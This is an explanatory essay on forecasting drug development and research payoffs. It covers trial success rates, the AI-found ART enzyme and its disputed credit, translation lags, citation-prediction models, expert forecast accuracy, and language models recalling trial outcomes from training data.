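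Wong, Siah and Lo (2019), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, arrived at a much higher figure. Using trials from 2000 to 2015, they put the likelihood of approval from Phase 1 at 13.8%. Their Phase 3 rate, 59%, is close to BIO's, and their Phase 1 rate, about two-thirds, is only slightly above BIO's for a similar period. The big gap is in Phase 2, where about half of their projects advanced, compared with under a third of BIO's. (Their phase rates don't multiply to 13.8%, because they calculated the overall figure directly from whole development histories.)

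Much of the gap probably comes from how they handled missing records. If a drug appeared in Phase 1 and Phase 3 but had no recorded Phase 2 trial, they assumed it had passed Phase 2. Suppose 80 drugs have Phase 2 records and 30 of them advance, a rate of 37.5%. If another 20 drugs reached Phase 3 with no Phase 2 record, counting them as successes raises the rate to 50% (50 out of 100). The assumption is reasonable, since those drugs did reach Phase 3, but it can count a drug that skipped Phase 2 as having passed it.

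The success rate also depends on whether it counts drugs or each disease a drug is tested against. If a company tests one cancer drug against four tumors and wins approval for one, the success rate is 25% by project and 100% by drug. Hay and colleagues (2014), in *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs*, found a likelihood of approval of 10.4% when they counted every disease and 15.3% when they counted only the leading disease for each drug. A rate that counts every disease is the right kind for forecasting whether a drug will be approved for kidney scarring, but it is too low for forecasting whether the drug will be approved for any disease at all.

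### Disease area and genetic support

In BIO's 2011–2020 data, drugs entering Phase 1 had a 23.9% chance of approval for blood disorders other than cancer, 5.9% for neurology, 5.3% for cancer and 3.6% for urology. The rate for rare diseases was 17.0%, partly because many of them have a single known genetic cause, and a drug that counteracts it can have a large effect, as Casgevy did in sickle cell disease. The rate for cancer is low partly because companies often try one drug against many types of tumor, and most of those attempts fail.

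Success rates for individual disease areas are less solid than the overall rates. Wong, Siah and Lo agree with BIO that cancer drugs have a low success rate, which they put at 3.4%, but they put the rate for cardiovascular drugs at 25.5%, while BIO puts it at 4.8%. A forecaster who used either cardiovascular figure without checking the other would be far too confident. When two sources differ fivefold on a narrow class of drugs, it makes sense to stay closer to the rate for all drugs.

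Human genetics gives a more useful adjustment. A target has genetic support for a disease if people who carry certain variants of its gene are more or less likely to get that disease. Such variants show what happens in people when the target is more or less active. BCL11A, the gene that Casgevy targets, had this support because variants near it affect how much fetal hemoglobin adults make.

Nelson and colleagues estimated in 2015 that choosing targets with genetic support could double the success rate in clinical development. Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, repeated the analysis with a decade of new genetic data. They checked which pairs of drug target and disease had genetic support, then compared how often pairs with and without it went from Phase 1 to market. Supported pairs succeeded 2.6 times as often, or 3.7 times as often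 when the evidence came from a catalogue of inherited disorders, where the responsible gene is usually clear. The advantage was largest in Phases 2 and 3, as expected if genetics helps to pick targets that matter for the disease.

BIO's 7.9% already includes some drugs with genetic support, so multiplying it by 2.6 to get 21% overstates the chance for a drug with that support. If such drugs made up one project in 20, the rates would be about 7.3% without support and 19% with it. Multiplying the 17% for rare diseases by 2.6 to get 44% would be a worse mistake, because drugs for rare diseases do well partly due to clear genetics, and the same advantage would be counted twice.

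### An enzyme with no known function

All these rates apply to discoveries with a drug, or at least a proposed use. On September 23, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a discovery that had neither. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a set of genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The set centers on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with a partner gene and a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside it. Anthropic named the system ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptases".

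Anthropic's scientists asked agents running its AI model, Claude, to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). The agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to human reviewers. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, one agent noticed repeats, counted them and searched the literature for similar systems.

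The comparison with CRISPR is based on the array, which in CRISPR stores short sequences that guide an enzyme to its target. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic) reports that ART arrays also produce a set of distinct RNAs, which suggests that those RNAs might direct the enzyme. In one virus, they made up as much as 8% of the viral RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably do something. However, the team had not shown that the enzyme is active, and the system's function was unknown in early October and still listed as unknown when Anthropic updated its page on October 28.

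Credit for the discovery is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, first came across the enzymes in 2022, and told the New York Times that the Copenhagen team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this work, but had shared parts of it with Claude while writing code and drafting manuscripts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre worried Anthropic had trained later models on that material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

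Mestre later told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding". But according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more plausible that human knowledge and direction had shaped the search to a greater extent than "autonomous" implies. Outsiders can't settle how far the findings overlap without the Copenhagen team's unpublished work. The answer would matter for a question about the first *AI-discovered* medicine, but much less for whether ART will lead to a medicine at all. It bears on the latter only in that, if people have studied these enzymes since 2022 without publishing a function, the function may not be easy to find.

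To forecast whether regulators will ever approve a medicine that uses ART, one could treat ART as a promising basic-science finding and use the 5% from the 2003 study. That base rate has a clear denominator, but it is probably too high, because all 101 findings in the study had an identifiable medical use and Anthropic can't name one for ART.

Another possible reference class is the systems most like ART. Anthropic writes that only a handful of known systems share ART's features, and that all of them are programmable and can, for example, cut, copy or paste DNA. If "a handful" means five, and CRISPR is the only one so far with an approved medicine, the rate is 20%. The class is so small that counting eight systems instead of five would cut the rate to 12.5%. It may also be biased towards success, since biologists pay most attention to systems that turn out to be useful.

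A broader class is the set of systems bacteria use to fight viruses, which often involve reverse transcriptases. Biologists have catalogued roughly 150 of them, and again only CRISPR has become a medicine, a rate of 0.7%. Unlike the previous rate, this one is biased downward, because biologists found most of these systems after 2018 and there has hardly been time to develop a medicine. The class is also a loose match for ART, which belongs to the viruses and may have nothing to do with defense.

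| Reference class | Approved medicines | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known bacterial defenses against viruses | 1 of about 150 | 0.7% |
| Promising claims from 1979 to 1983 | 5 of 101 | 5% |
| Systems with ART's features, assuming five | 1 of 5 | 20% |

The estimates differ by a factor of 30, although each comes from a defensible reference class. Anthropic's announcement opens with restriction enzymes, Taq polymerase and CRISPR, three natural oddities that became essential tools. These examples suggest a fourth reference class, which forecasters should not use because its success rate is 100% only as a result of selecting discoveries that succeeded.

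Adding a deadline also changes the success rates. Researchers first reported CRISPR's repeats in 1987, and regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine in 2023, 36 years later. If the question were whether an ART medicine will be approved within 20 years of the announcement, the class with the highest rate would have no successes.

The three estimates imply different chances that ART becomes a tool good enough to put ten medicines into trials. BIO's 7.9% applies to a single project, but a working gene-editing tool would produce many. If ten ART medicines entered Phase 1 and their fates were independent, the chance that at least one would win approval is 1 − 0.921¹⁰, or 56%. That figure is on the high side, because a safety problem with the enzyme could stop all ten. Using 56%, an overall estimate of 20% implies a 36% chance that ART becomes such a tool, an estimate of 5% implies 9%, and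 0.7% implies about 1%.

A biologist can judge that chance more directly than the chance of an approval decades away. An estimate of 36% looks much too high for an enzyme that nobody has yet shown to be active, and 1% to 9% is easier to defend. Several biologists made a similar point about the announcement. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) relays the argument, from a widely shared post, that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and the real discovery is working out what it does. If experiments showed that ART's RNAs guide the enzyme to chosen stretches of DNA, the comparison with CRISPR would be much stronger, and an estimate near 20% would be reasonable. If they showed that the RNAs do some routine job for the virus, even 0.7% might be too high.

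## When the payoff of research becomes visible

A few experiments could show within a year or two what ART does, but it may take decades to learn whether it leads to a medicine. Most discoveries have a gap like this, so anyone judging them has to decide which sign of a payoff to look for. For the kidney drug, the earliest sign might be a clinical trial or a patent that cites the paper identifying the protein. Later, the FDA might approve the drug, and eventually half of eligible patients might be taking it. Finally, health statistics might show that fewer people need dialysis than would have without it. These four stages (an early sign, an approval, wide use, and a measurable gain in health or productivity) can be decades apart, and the earliest is the weakest evidence that anybody benefits.

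### The wait for each moment

Patents list earlier work relevant to an invention, including scientific papers, so a paper's first patent citation shows when the research was first connected to something a company might sell. Ke (2018), in *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, matched US patents to the 23 million biomedical papers published up to 2013 and found that patents had cited only 4% of them. The share was 14% in biotechnology journals and under 2% in general medical ones. A citation doesn't prove that the inventor used the paper, because patent examiners add citations too.

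Estimates of how long a paper takes to receive its first patent citation vary widely. Nelson, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research*, found an average of 4.7 years, while *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) gives 10.5 years for clinical papers and less for basic science. Both averages are probably too low because they leave out papers that no patent has cited yet.

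Counting every paper avoids this problem. *Interdisciplinary research and technological impact* (2020) found that patents had cited 5.6% of papers in biochemistry and molecular biology within five years of publication, and 18.3% within 15. *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks* reports a similar share, 17.6%, for 18,197 papers from the early 1980s supported by a US funder of basic research. In one new field, *Scientific and Technological Developments in Brain-Computer Interfaces* found an average of 8.8 years between an article and the patent that cites it, with no clear trend over time.

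Citations in clinical trials and guidelines are closer to patients. Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, followed every paper that PubMed lists for 1995. Within 20 years, 25% of them had been cited in at least one trial or guideline. The share was 30.4% for papers purely about humans and 14.1% for papers on animals, cells or molecules alone. These rates are far above the 5% of promising findings that reached licensed use in the 2003 study, even though researchers had already named a medical use for those findings. Citation is easier to achieve than licensed use, because a trial report cites about 25 papers, many of them only as background.

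Approval takes much longer, with the medians of 22 and 36 years that researchers have measured starting from work on the target. Researchers usually measure the wait for wide use from a later point, the publication of evidence that a treatment works. The 15-year average for five cancer control practices comes from *Translating Evidence from Research to Practice for Select Interventions in Cancer Control* (Khan, Neta and Chambers, 2022), which defined wide use as 50% uptake, as Balas and Boren had. One of the practices passed 50% four years before the first guideline recommended it, so the signs of a payoff don't always appear in the expected order. Khan and colleagues could study only five practices because few have good records of use over time.

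Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, object that the older uptake estimates predate smartphones and specialists in spreading new practices. These changes may have shortened the wait, but they offer no newer measurement. They also point out that nobody has established how fast uptake *should* be. Ivermectin spread without good evidence during the COVID-19 pandemic, as lidocaine had decades earlier.

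The delay before a measurable gain in health is the hardest to determine. Health improves for many reasons at once, and economists who estimate the gain from research generally have to assume a lag to decide which research to credit.

### How delay changes the value of research

A British study of cardiovascular research between 1975 and 2005 shows how much the assumed lag between spending and health benefits affects the estimated return. Economists calculated an internal rate of return of 39%, which is the annual interest rate at which the money spent would have grown into the benefits received. This is equivalent to 39 pence a year forever for each pound of public or charitable money. Spillovers to the wider economy accounted for 30 percentage points and better health for 9. The economists assumed a lag of 17 years when they calculated the health return. It rose to 13% with a lag of 10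 years and fell to 6% with a lag of 25.

The annual return on research depends on how long its benefits take to arrive. If £1 of research produces a single health benefit worth £4.33 after 17 years, the return is 9% a year, because 1.09¹⁷ = 4.33. The same benefit would return 15.8% a year if it came after 10 years, and 6% if it came after 25. The study's figure for 10 years is lower than 15.8%, probably because real benefits arrive over many years instead of all at once.

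Cutting the lag from 17 years to 10 therefore raises the health return by almost half, even if no additional discovery succeeds. An AI system that found nothing new but brought the same treatments to patients seven years sooner could be very valuable. Saving seven years in the laboratory would have this effect only if the later stages didn't take longer as a result.

These returns also depend on assumptions unrelated to timing. A Canadian study of cardiovascular research assumed a 13-year lag and found a return of 20.6%, with a range of 10.3% to 35.1%. The economists produced this range by varying several assumptions together. For the optimistic case, they assumed a lag of 10 years rather than the pessimistic 17, put a higher value on a year of healthy life, and gave Canadian research more of the credit for new treatments. So the difference between the British and Canadian results is weak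 evidence of which country's research reached patients faster.

### How well early signs predict later use

Hutchins and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a trial or guideline would ever cite a given paper. The model used how often other papers cited the paper, its subjects, and the subjects of the papers citing it. The subjects came from the standard headings that librarians assign, such as "human", "animal", "disease" and "drug". Using only information available two years after publication, the model reached an AUC of 0.80, and 84% of its predictions were correct.

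About 19% of the papers seem to have received a clinical citation, so always predicting "no" would have been right 81% of the time, only slightly less often than the model's 84%. A better guide is the F1 score of 0.56, which combines the share of flagged papers that were later cited with the share of later-cited papers that the model flagged. If both shares were 56%, then out of 1,000 papers, 190 would receive a clinical citation. The model would flag 190 papers, 106 of them correctly, and would miss 84 of the papers that were later cited. This makes the model useful for narrowing a search, but the lack of a flag would be a poor reason to give up on a paper.

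Most of the information came from who cited the paper. Using only the paper's own headings for human, animal and molecular research lowered the F1 score to 0.08, and adding headings for drugs, diseases and therapies raised it only to 0.36. When Hutchins and colleagues added made-up citations from molecular and cell biology papers, the predicted chance of a clinical citation fell slightly. Citations from papers about human disease and treatment raised it sharply. For the kidney drug, a citation from a group studying patients would be a better sign than several from groups studying the protein in yeast.

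The model also predicted clinical citations better than scientists' ratings did. Reviewers had rated how likely certain papers were to improve human health, and Hutchins and colleagues checked 985 of these ratings against later clinical citations. The reviewers' AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.85 for the model, using the information available at the time of the reviews. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the reviewers hadn't been asked to predict citations. A reviewer could be right that a paper would improve health and still be marked wrong if no trial cited it directly.

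Hutchins and colleagues also tested whether a high score predicts success after the citation. Trials citing a paper with a top score were only about 5% more likely to report positive results or lead to the next phase than trials citing a paper with a bottom score. So although the model is fairly good at predicting which research will enter clinical work, it is nearly useless for predicting whether that work will succeed. A forecast of the kidney drug's Phase 2 result should give the drug's score very little weight.

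Nelson and colleagues later built a larger model that predicts whether a patent will cite a paper and whether a guideline or policy document will. Guidelines are instructions for doctors, so they are closer to wide use than trials are. The model used the text of titles and abstracts and details of the authors, journal and citations. Its AUC was about 0.92 for both outcomes, compared with about 0.76 for citation counts alone. The AUC stayed above 0.90 when they trained the model on papers up to 2013 and tested it on papers from the next four years.

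Even an AUC of 0.92 leaves many false alarms when the outcome is rare. Of the 17.1 million papers with at least one citation, guidelines and policy documents had cited 16,752, or about one in 1,000. A model with this AUC might catch 83% of those papers while wrongly flagging 17% of the rest. Out of a million papers, it would flag about 830 correctly and 170,000 wrongly, so only about one flagged paper in 200 would be cited in a guideline or policy document, which is five times the base rate.

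Some of the model's accuracy may also come from recognizing the kinds of paper that guidelines usually cite, rather than from identifying promising findings. *Tobacco Control* had more guideline and policy citations per paper than any other journal, and a model can learn to favor papers about smoking policy whether or not the policies work. Nelson and colleagues found that the model did well within each of the eight largest medical fields, which counts against this explanation, although those fields are broad. A separate model for a narrower subject did worse. *What predicts citation counts and translational impact in headache research?* reports an AUC of 0.71 for guideline and policy citations, using 8,600 papers from three headache journals. That model had far less data to learn from, so the narrow subject may not be the only reason it did worse.

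How common these early signs are depends on the outcome and the papers studied. *Machine learning to promote translational research* covers 43,091 British dementia papers. Patents had cited 7% of them, and clinical trials had cited 2%. Hutchins and colleagues found 25% rather than 2% for papers from 1995, partly because they also counted citations in guidelines and allowed 20 years for citations to appear. A forecaster who used 25% as the chance that a trial would soon cite a new dementia paper would greatly overestimate it.

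### Forecasting the payoff before funding

All these models work only on published papers, but funders have to choose before the research exists. In 2023 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, and Metaculus tested whether forecasts could help. Their public tournament, *FRO-Casting*, had 30 questions about five life-science proposals. Each proposal was for a focused research organization, a temporary nonprofit that would receive about $50 million over five years to solve one technical problem. Subject experts, three professional forecasters and members of the public made predictions.

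Each proposal had two milestones. For each milestone, forecasters estimated the probability that the team would reach it before 2031 if funded by 2025. They also predicted the scientific and social impact scores that a panel would give the achievement in 2032. The scores ran from 1 to 10, and each extra point meant twice the impact. In the 19 expert reviews reported in *Predicting Progress* (Wu, 2024), average probabilities ranged from 55% to 88% for the first milestones and from 34% to 47% for the second, more ambitious ones.

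The organizers then combined probability and impact into an expected value. When the second milestone builds on the first, the formula is

expected value = *u*₁*P*₁ + (*u*₂ − *u*₁)*P*₂

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the chances of reaching each milestone, *u*₁ is the impact of reaching the first, and *u*₂ is the impact of reaching both. In one proposal, the experts gave the first milestone an 88% chance and the second 36%. Converting their average scores gives impacts of about 49 and 246. The first milestone then contributes 0.88 × 49 = 43 to the expected value, and the second adds 0.36 × 197 = 71. The long shot is worth more than the near-certainty. This is the main attraction of the method, because ordinary grant review tends to penalize risky proposals.

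The quality of the forecasts is limited by the quality of the milestones. Some reviewers noticed that a team could meet the wording of a milestone without achieving much, which makes the milestone more likely to be met but lowers its impact. Others had too little detail about the planned methods to judge whether they would work. In a proposal to map how the neurons of a small worm respond to signals, the first milestone was a tool for recording every neuron and the second was a model that predicted their activity. One reviewer rated the model's scientific impact lower than the tool's, apparently judging the model on its own instead of counting the tool it depended on. Wu recommends defining each later milestone to include the earlier ones.

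Nobody can score the forecasts yet. The milestone questions run until the end of 2030, and they have no answer for any proposal that didn't get funding in time. Even if all five proposals got funding in time, ten milestones would be too few to show reliably who forecasts best. The milestones are research results, such as screening a library of virus genes and publishing the promising ones, so a team could reach them without anyone using its work. The impact scores are meant to cover later benefits, but the panel will itself be forecasting most of those in 2032.

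### How much to infer from no payoff yet

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In July 2021, DeepMind published the version that made it famous, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. If regulators had not approved any drug that depended on AlphaFold five years after publication, should that make us doubt that it will transform medicine?

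It should, but only slightly. Drugs spend a median of eight years in human trials and review, so an approval within five years would be surprising even for a transformative tool. Say the chance of one was 10% if AlphaFold is transformative and 2% if it isn't, and that we started out thinking the two were equally likely. The chance of seeing no approval is then 90% in the first case and 98% in the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability that AlphaFold is transformative becomes

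0.90 × 0.5 / (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.5) = 48%

An approval would have been much stronger evidence, raising the probability from 50% to 83%. But there was only a 6% chance of seeing one, so we were unlikely to learn much by waiting five years for an approval.

The absence of a payoff becomes more informative as the deadline lengthens, or if we look for an earlier sign. The chances in this table are invented, and each row starts from 50%:

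| What has not happened | Chance of it if transformative | Chance of it if not | Updated chance that the tool is transformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval within 5 years | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Approval within 10 years | 40% | 6% | 39% |
| Approval within 20 years | 90% | 20% | 11% |
| First human trial within 5 years | 80% | 40% | 25% |

After five years, the lack of a human trial would be much stronger evidence against the tool than the lack of an approval. But a trial is weaker evidence of benefit than an approval, and with these figures it would raise the probability only to 67%.

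When an ordinary paper goes five years without a patent citation, its chance of getting one within 15 years of publication falls by only about a quarter. Of 1,000 papers in biochemistry and molecular biology, patents cite 56 within five years and 183 within 15. So of the 944 papers without a patent citation after five years, 127 (13.5%) get one in the next ten, compared with a chance of 18.3% at publication.

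Some papers take even longer. *Sleeping beauties cited in patents* covers 389 physics papers that other scientists ignored for ten years before rediscovering them. Patents cited 16% of these papers, compared with about 4% of papers in general, and the first patent citation came 13.7 years after publication on average. The study leaves out the much larger number of papers that stayed forgotten, so these figures don't make neglect a good sign.

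How much a missing approval should change someone's mind also depends on what they predicted. Suppose an enthusiast had claimed that AlphaFold would transform medicine *quickly*, with a 60% chance of an approved drug within five years. If we initially thought this claim and the view that AlphaFold isn't transformative were equally likely, five years without an approval would lower the claim's probability from 50% to 29%. It would barely lower the probability of the claim that AlphaFold will transform medicine at the usual pace of drug development.

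## How well people and models predict clinical trial results

Phase 2 and Phase 3 trial results come years before a drug is widely used, and they are far more informative about the drug than a patent citation is. Someone who could predict them reliably would know early which discoveries were likely to reach patients. In most studies, specialists' forecasts have been no more accurate than a simple base rate, even for their own trials. Computer models can rank trials better than chance, but their highest scores come from trials whose results were public before the test, and they do much worse on new trials.

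### Oncologists, neurologists and trial investigators

Much of the evidence on specialists comes from a group around Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist at McGill University. In one of its studies, Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues (2020) asked 137 oncologists how likely trials in their own specialty were to meet their primary endpoints. The study covered five trials in each of three specialties, and 40% of the 15 succeeded. The average forecast was 34%, so the oncologists were slightly too pessimistic overall. McGill University's *How well can you predict the outcome of clinical trials?* (2018), an early notice of the group's work with cancer experts, described the experts' forecasts as inaccurate and, if anything, too pessimistic.

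The oncologists were barely better than chance at telling trials that would succeed from those that would fail, with an AUC of 0.52 (chance is 0.5). Their average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. A formula based on the success rates of past trials scored 0.19.

Pooling the oncologists' forecasts improved their score from 0.29 to 0.25. Averaging helps whenever people disagree, whether or not they know anything. Suppose one oncologist gives a trial a 10% chance and another gives it 70%, and the trial fails. They score 0.01 and 0.49, an average of 0.25, while their average forecast of 40% scores 0.16. If the trial succeeds, the pooled forecast is also better by 0.09. Averaging removes extreme guesses, but it doesn't add knowledge that nobody in the group has. The AUC of the pooled forecasts was 0.43, which on 15 trials is no different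 from guessing.

Neurologists did no better. In *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response for 3 neurology randomized trials* (2020), Pavel Atanasov, Kimmelman and colleagues asked 71 experts to predict the results of one trial each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. The experts' pooled forecasts were less accurate than a neutral forecast, one that favored no outcome, on the stroke trial and about equally accurate on the other two. Fewer than one in five experts beat the neutral forecast.

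Both studies covered few trials, and the experts had little reason to try hard. In an interview for The ASCO Post's *Ethical considerations before launching a clinical cancer trial*, one of the researchers on the oncology study said that better incentives might have changed the results, and that the team was writing up another study in which oncologists showed "surprisingly high skill". To test whether practice helps, Doussau, Kane and colleagues, in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, randomly assigned breast cancer and blood cancer specialists to a short training module with feedback or to no training. The training made no detectable difference. Both groups had an average Brier score a little above 0.2, clearly better than the 0.29 in the earlier study. The trials were different, so the specialists may have been more skilled or their trials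 may have been easier to predict.

*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials by email, and 740 replied. They gave separate probabilities that their trial would show a statistically significant benefit on its primary outcome, recruit as many patients as planned, and finish on schedule. The table compares their forecasts with those of the oncologists. The last column gives the score for a forecast based only on past trials.

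| Forecasters | Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | Base-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 oncologists | Success of 15 cancer trials | 34% | 40% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 104 investigators | Success of their own trial | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 281 investigators | Full recruitment | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 536 investigators | Finishing on time | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

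The investigators were too optimistic about everything they forecast, most of all the schedule. They had some knowledge of which trials were promising (their AUC was 0.76), but they gave probabilities so high that their forecasts of trial success were no more accurate than the base rate.

Correcting for a known bias would remove much of the error. If forecasts are too high by an average of *b*, subtracting *b* from each one lowers the Brier score by *b*². The investigators overestimated full recruitment by 36 percentage points, and 0.36² is 0.13, so this correction would have lowered their score from 0.38 to 0.25. For success, it would have lowered the score from 0.25 to about 0.22, slightly better than the base rate. These corrections use hindsight, and only one investigator in six answered the survey, so the next group may have a different bias. Still, if the kidney drug's lead investigator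 gave its Phase 2 trial a 70% chance, a forecaster should probably treat that as closer to 55%. Planned completion dates are even less reliable. Among finished trials registered from 2013 to 2017, only 27% finished on time.

The oncologists were judging other people's trials, which may be why they were pessimistic while the investigators were optimistic. But the two groups forecast different trials, so comparing them can't establish this.

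### Whether cancer experiments would replicate

A drug program usually starts from experiments in cells and animals, and if those results are wrong, the trial will probably fail. So Kimmelman's group also tested whether scientists can tell which laboratory results will hold up. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, surveyed 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees about six mouse experiments that other laboratories were about to repeat for the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. Participants estimated the chance that each repeat would find a statistically significant effect, and the chance that it would find one as large as the original.

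On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance of a significant effect and a 50% chance of a large enough one. Five of the six repeats had results by the time of the analysis, and none had succeeded on either measure. The average Brier score was 0.40 overall and 0.55 for significance. Pooling the forecasts would hardly have helped, because most people erred in the same direction. The pooled forecast for significance would have been 75%, which scores 0.56 when the event doesn't happen.

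An available base rate would have done much better. Scientists at the drug company Amgen had already reported that they couldn't reproduce 89% of a set of preclinical cancer findings. Forecasting an 11% chance of success for every experiment would have scored 0.01.

That near-perfect score makes the base rate look like a better forecast than it was. Since all five repeats failed, whoever gave the lowest probabilities was bound to score best, and nobody could show skill at telling good experiments from bad ones. A failed repeat also doesn't prove that the original was wrong. Critics judged two of the replication studies uninterpretable, and the laboratories had trouble obtaining the original protocols and materials. The researchers may have overestimated both how often published results are true and how easily another team could repeat the work.

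Researchers whose own work was more widely cited gave more accurate forecasts. But those working closest to an experiment's subject did worse at predicting significance, scoring 0.61 compared with 0.52 for researchers from elsewhere in the field. This difference was marginal, though it fits with the investigators' optimism about their own trials. More confident researchers were also less accurate. In a similar study of economics experiments, however, scientists' forecasts did track the results.

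### Models built on past trials

A statistical model learns from a table of past trials. Each row is a trial or a drug, and the columns record the outcome, the molecule, its target, the disease, the sponsor's record and design features such as the number of patients and the primary endpoint. The model finds combinations of features that were associated with success and uses them to score a new trial.

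*Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals* (2019), by Lo, Siah and Wong, is the standard early example. Their model used more than 140 features to predict whether a drug would eventually be approved, with an AUC of 0.78 for drugs that had been through Phase 2 and 0.81 for drugs that had been through Phase 3. Novartis later held an internal contest to improve on the Phase 2 model, and the two winning teams reached AUCs of 0.88 and 0.84.

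These figures measure how well the models predict a drug's approval once its Phase 2 trial is over, though they are often quoted as if the models could predict the trial's result. Among the most informative features in Lo, Siah and Wong's model were the trial's outcome, whether the company had completed it, and how fast it had recruited patients. Most of this information doesn't exist before the trial, but the model could be useful to a company deciding whether to buy the kidney drug after Phase 2.

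Predicting the trial itself is harder. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.66 for Phase 1, 0.60 for Phase 2 and 0.66 for Phase 3, for a model that doesn't use a large language model. Phase 2, which has the lowest pass rate, was the hardest to predict. Of the Phase 2 trials the model marked as successes, 85% did succeed, but the other reported figures imply that about 79% of all the Phase 2 trials counted as successes, so marking every trial as a success would have been right almost as often. That 79% is far above the 29% of projects that advance from Phase 2 in BIO's data, so "success" here must mean something easier than advancing to the next phase.

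Wizwand's leaderboard *Clinical Trial Outcome Prediction on Clinical Trials (Phase 2)* lists AUCs from 0.65 to 0.88 for six published models. The ranking means little because the models use different trials and different information.

To forecast whether the kidney drug will advance from Phase 2, we can start with BIO's 29% chance and adjust it for a model's score. If the scores of successful and failed drugs form two bell curves of equal width, a score typical of successful drugs multiplies the odds by e^(*z*²), where the area under the standard normal curve to the left of *z* equals the model's AUC. A score typical of failed drugs divides the odds by the same amount.

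| AUC | Chance if the drug scores like a typical failure | Chance if it scores like a typical success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 26% | 32% |
| 0.78 | 18% | 42% |
| 0.88 | 9% | 62% |

A model with an AUC of 0.65 makes little difference for most drugs, but one with an AUC of 0.88 would change many investment decisions. It is therefore important to know whether a model can reach 0.88 on trials that haven't reported results yet.

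### Insilico's 79%

Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, reports that its forecasting system, inClinico, predicted Phase 2 outcomes with 79% accuracy. The figure comes from a 2023 paper by Aliper and colleagues at the company, *Prediction of Clinical Trials Outcomes Based on Target Choice and Clinical Trial Design with Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence*. InClinico combines biological data on the target and disease with text, the trial's design and the molecule's chemistry.

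The paper also reports an AUC of 0.88, the highest on Wizwand's list, where it appears beside a sample of 55,653 trials. The AUC comes from what Insilico called a "quasi-prospective" test, in which the company trained the system on earlier trials and tested it on later ones whose results already existed. The 79% comes from a separate, stronger kind of test, in which Insilico published dated forecasts before the trials reported. It counts only the forecasts whose trials had reported by the time of the paper.

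The dated forecasts covered only several trials. An accuracy of 79% requires at least 14 trials, with 11 forecasts correct, and a sample of 14 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 49% to 95%. The accuracy also has to be compared with a base rate. If trials succeeded at BIO's rate, someone who predicted failure every time would be right 71% of the time. Insilico's set may have had a different share of successes, since the company chose which trials to forecast. Its own scientists also scored the results. The forecasts are good evidence that Insilico was willing to test inClinico in public, but much weaker evidence that inClinico beats the base rate.

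### Results that the model has already seen

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text, including press releases, journal articles and news reports about trials. If someone asks one today whether a 2021 trial will succeed, it can answer correctly because the result was in its training data. Telling it to ignore the result doesn't reliably help, since the result may still affect the answer without appearing in the explanation.

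*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) measured how much this matters using 675 Phase 3 cancer trials from the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. Four language models estimated the chance that each trial would finish rather than stop early. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an AUC of 0.92 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 0.87, compared with 0.72 for a conventional statistical model.

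Some of this came from a flaw in the data. Before a trial, the registry lists the number of patients the sponsor plans to enroll. Afterwards it lists the actual number, which is low if the trial stopped early. The median was 296 patients for completed trials and 96 for stopped ones, so this number gave the models a clue about the outcome. The conventional model depended on it almost entirely, and its AUC fell to 0.56 without it. The language models' AUCs fell much less, with Claude's falling only to 0.90.

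The larger problem was that the language models remembered many of the trials. Fezzi removed each trial's title and registry number, left the description of its design, and asked the models whether they recognized it. Claude gave the exact eight-digit registry number, which can't be guessed from the design, for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, and the other two for more than 40%. When given only the title and registry number, the models predicted the outcomes about as well as they had with the full description.

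A trial's outcome can be public long before the registry posts it, so testing on trials with recently posted results, as researchers often do, doesn't avoid this problem. Claude recognized 66% of the trials with the newest results, about the same share as for older ones.

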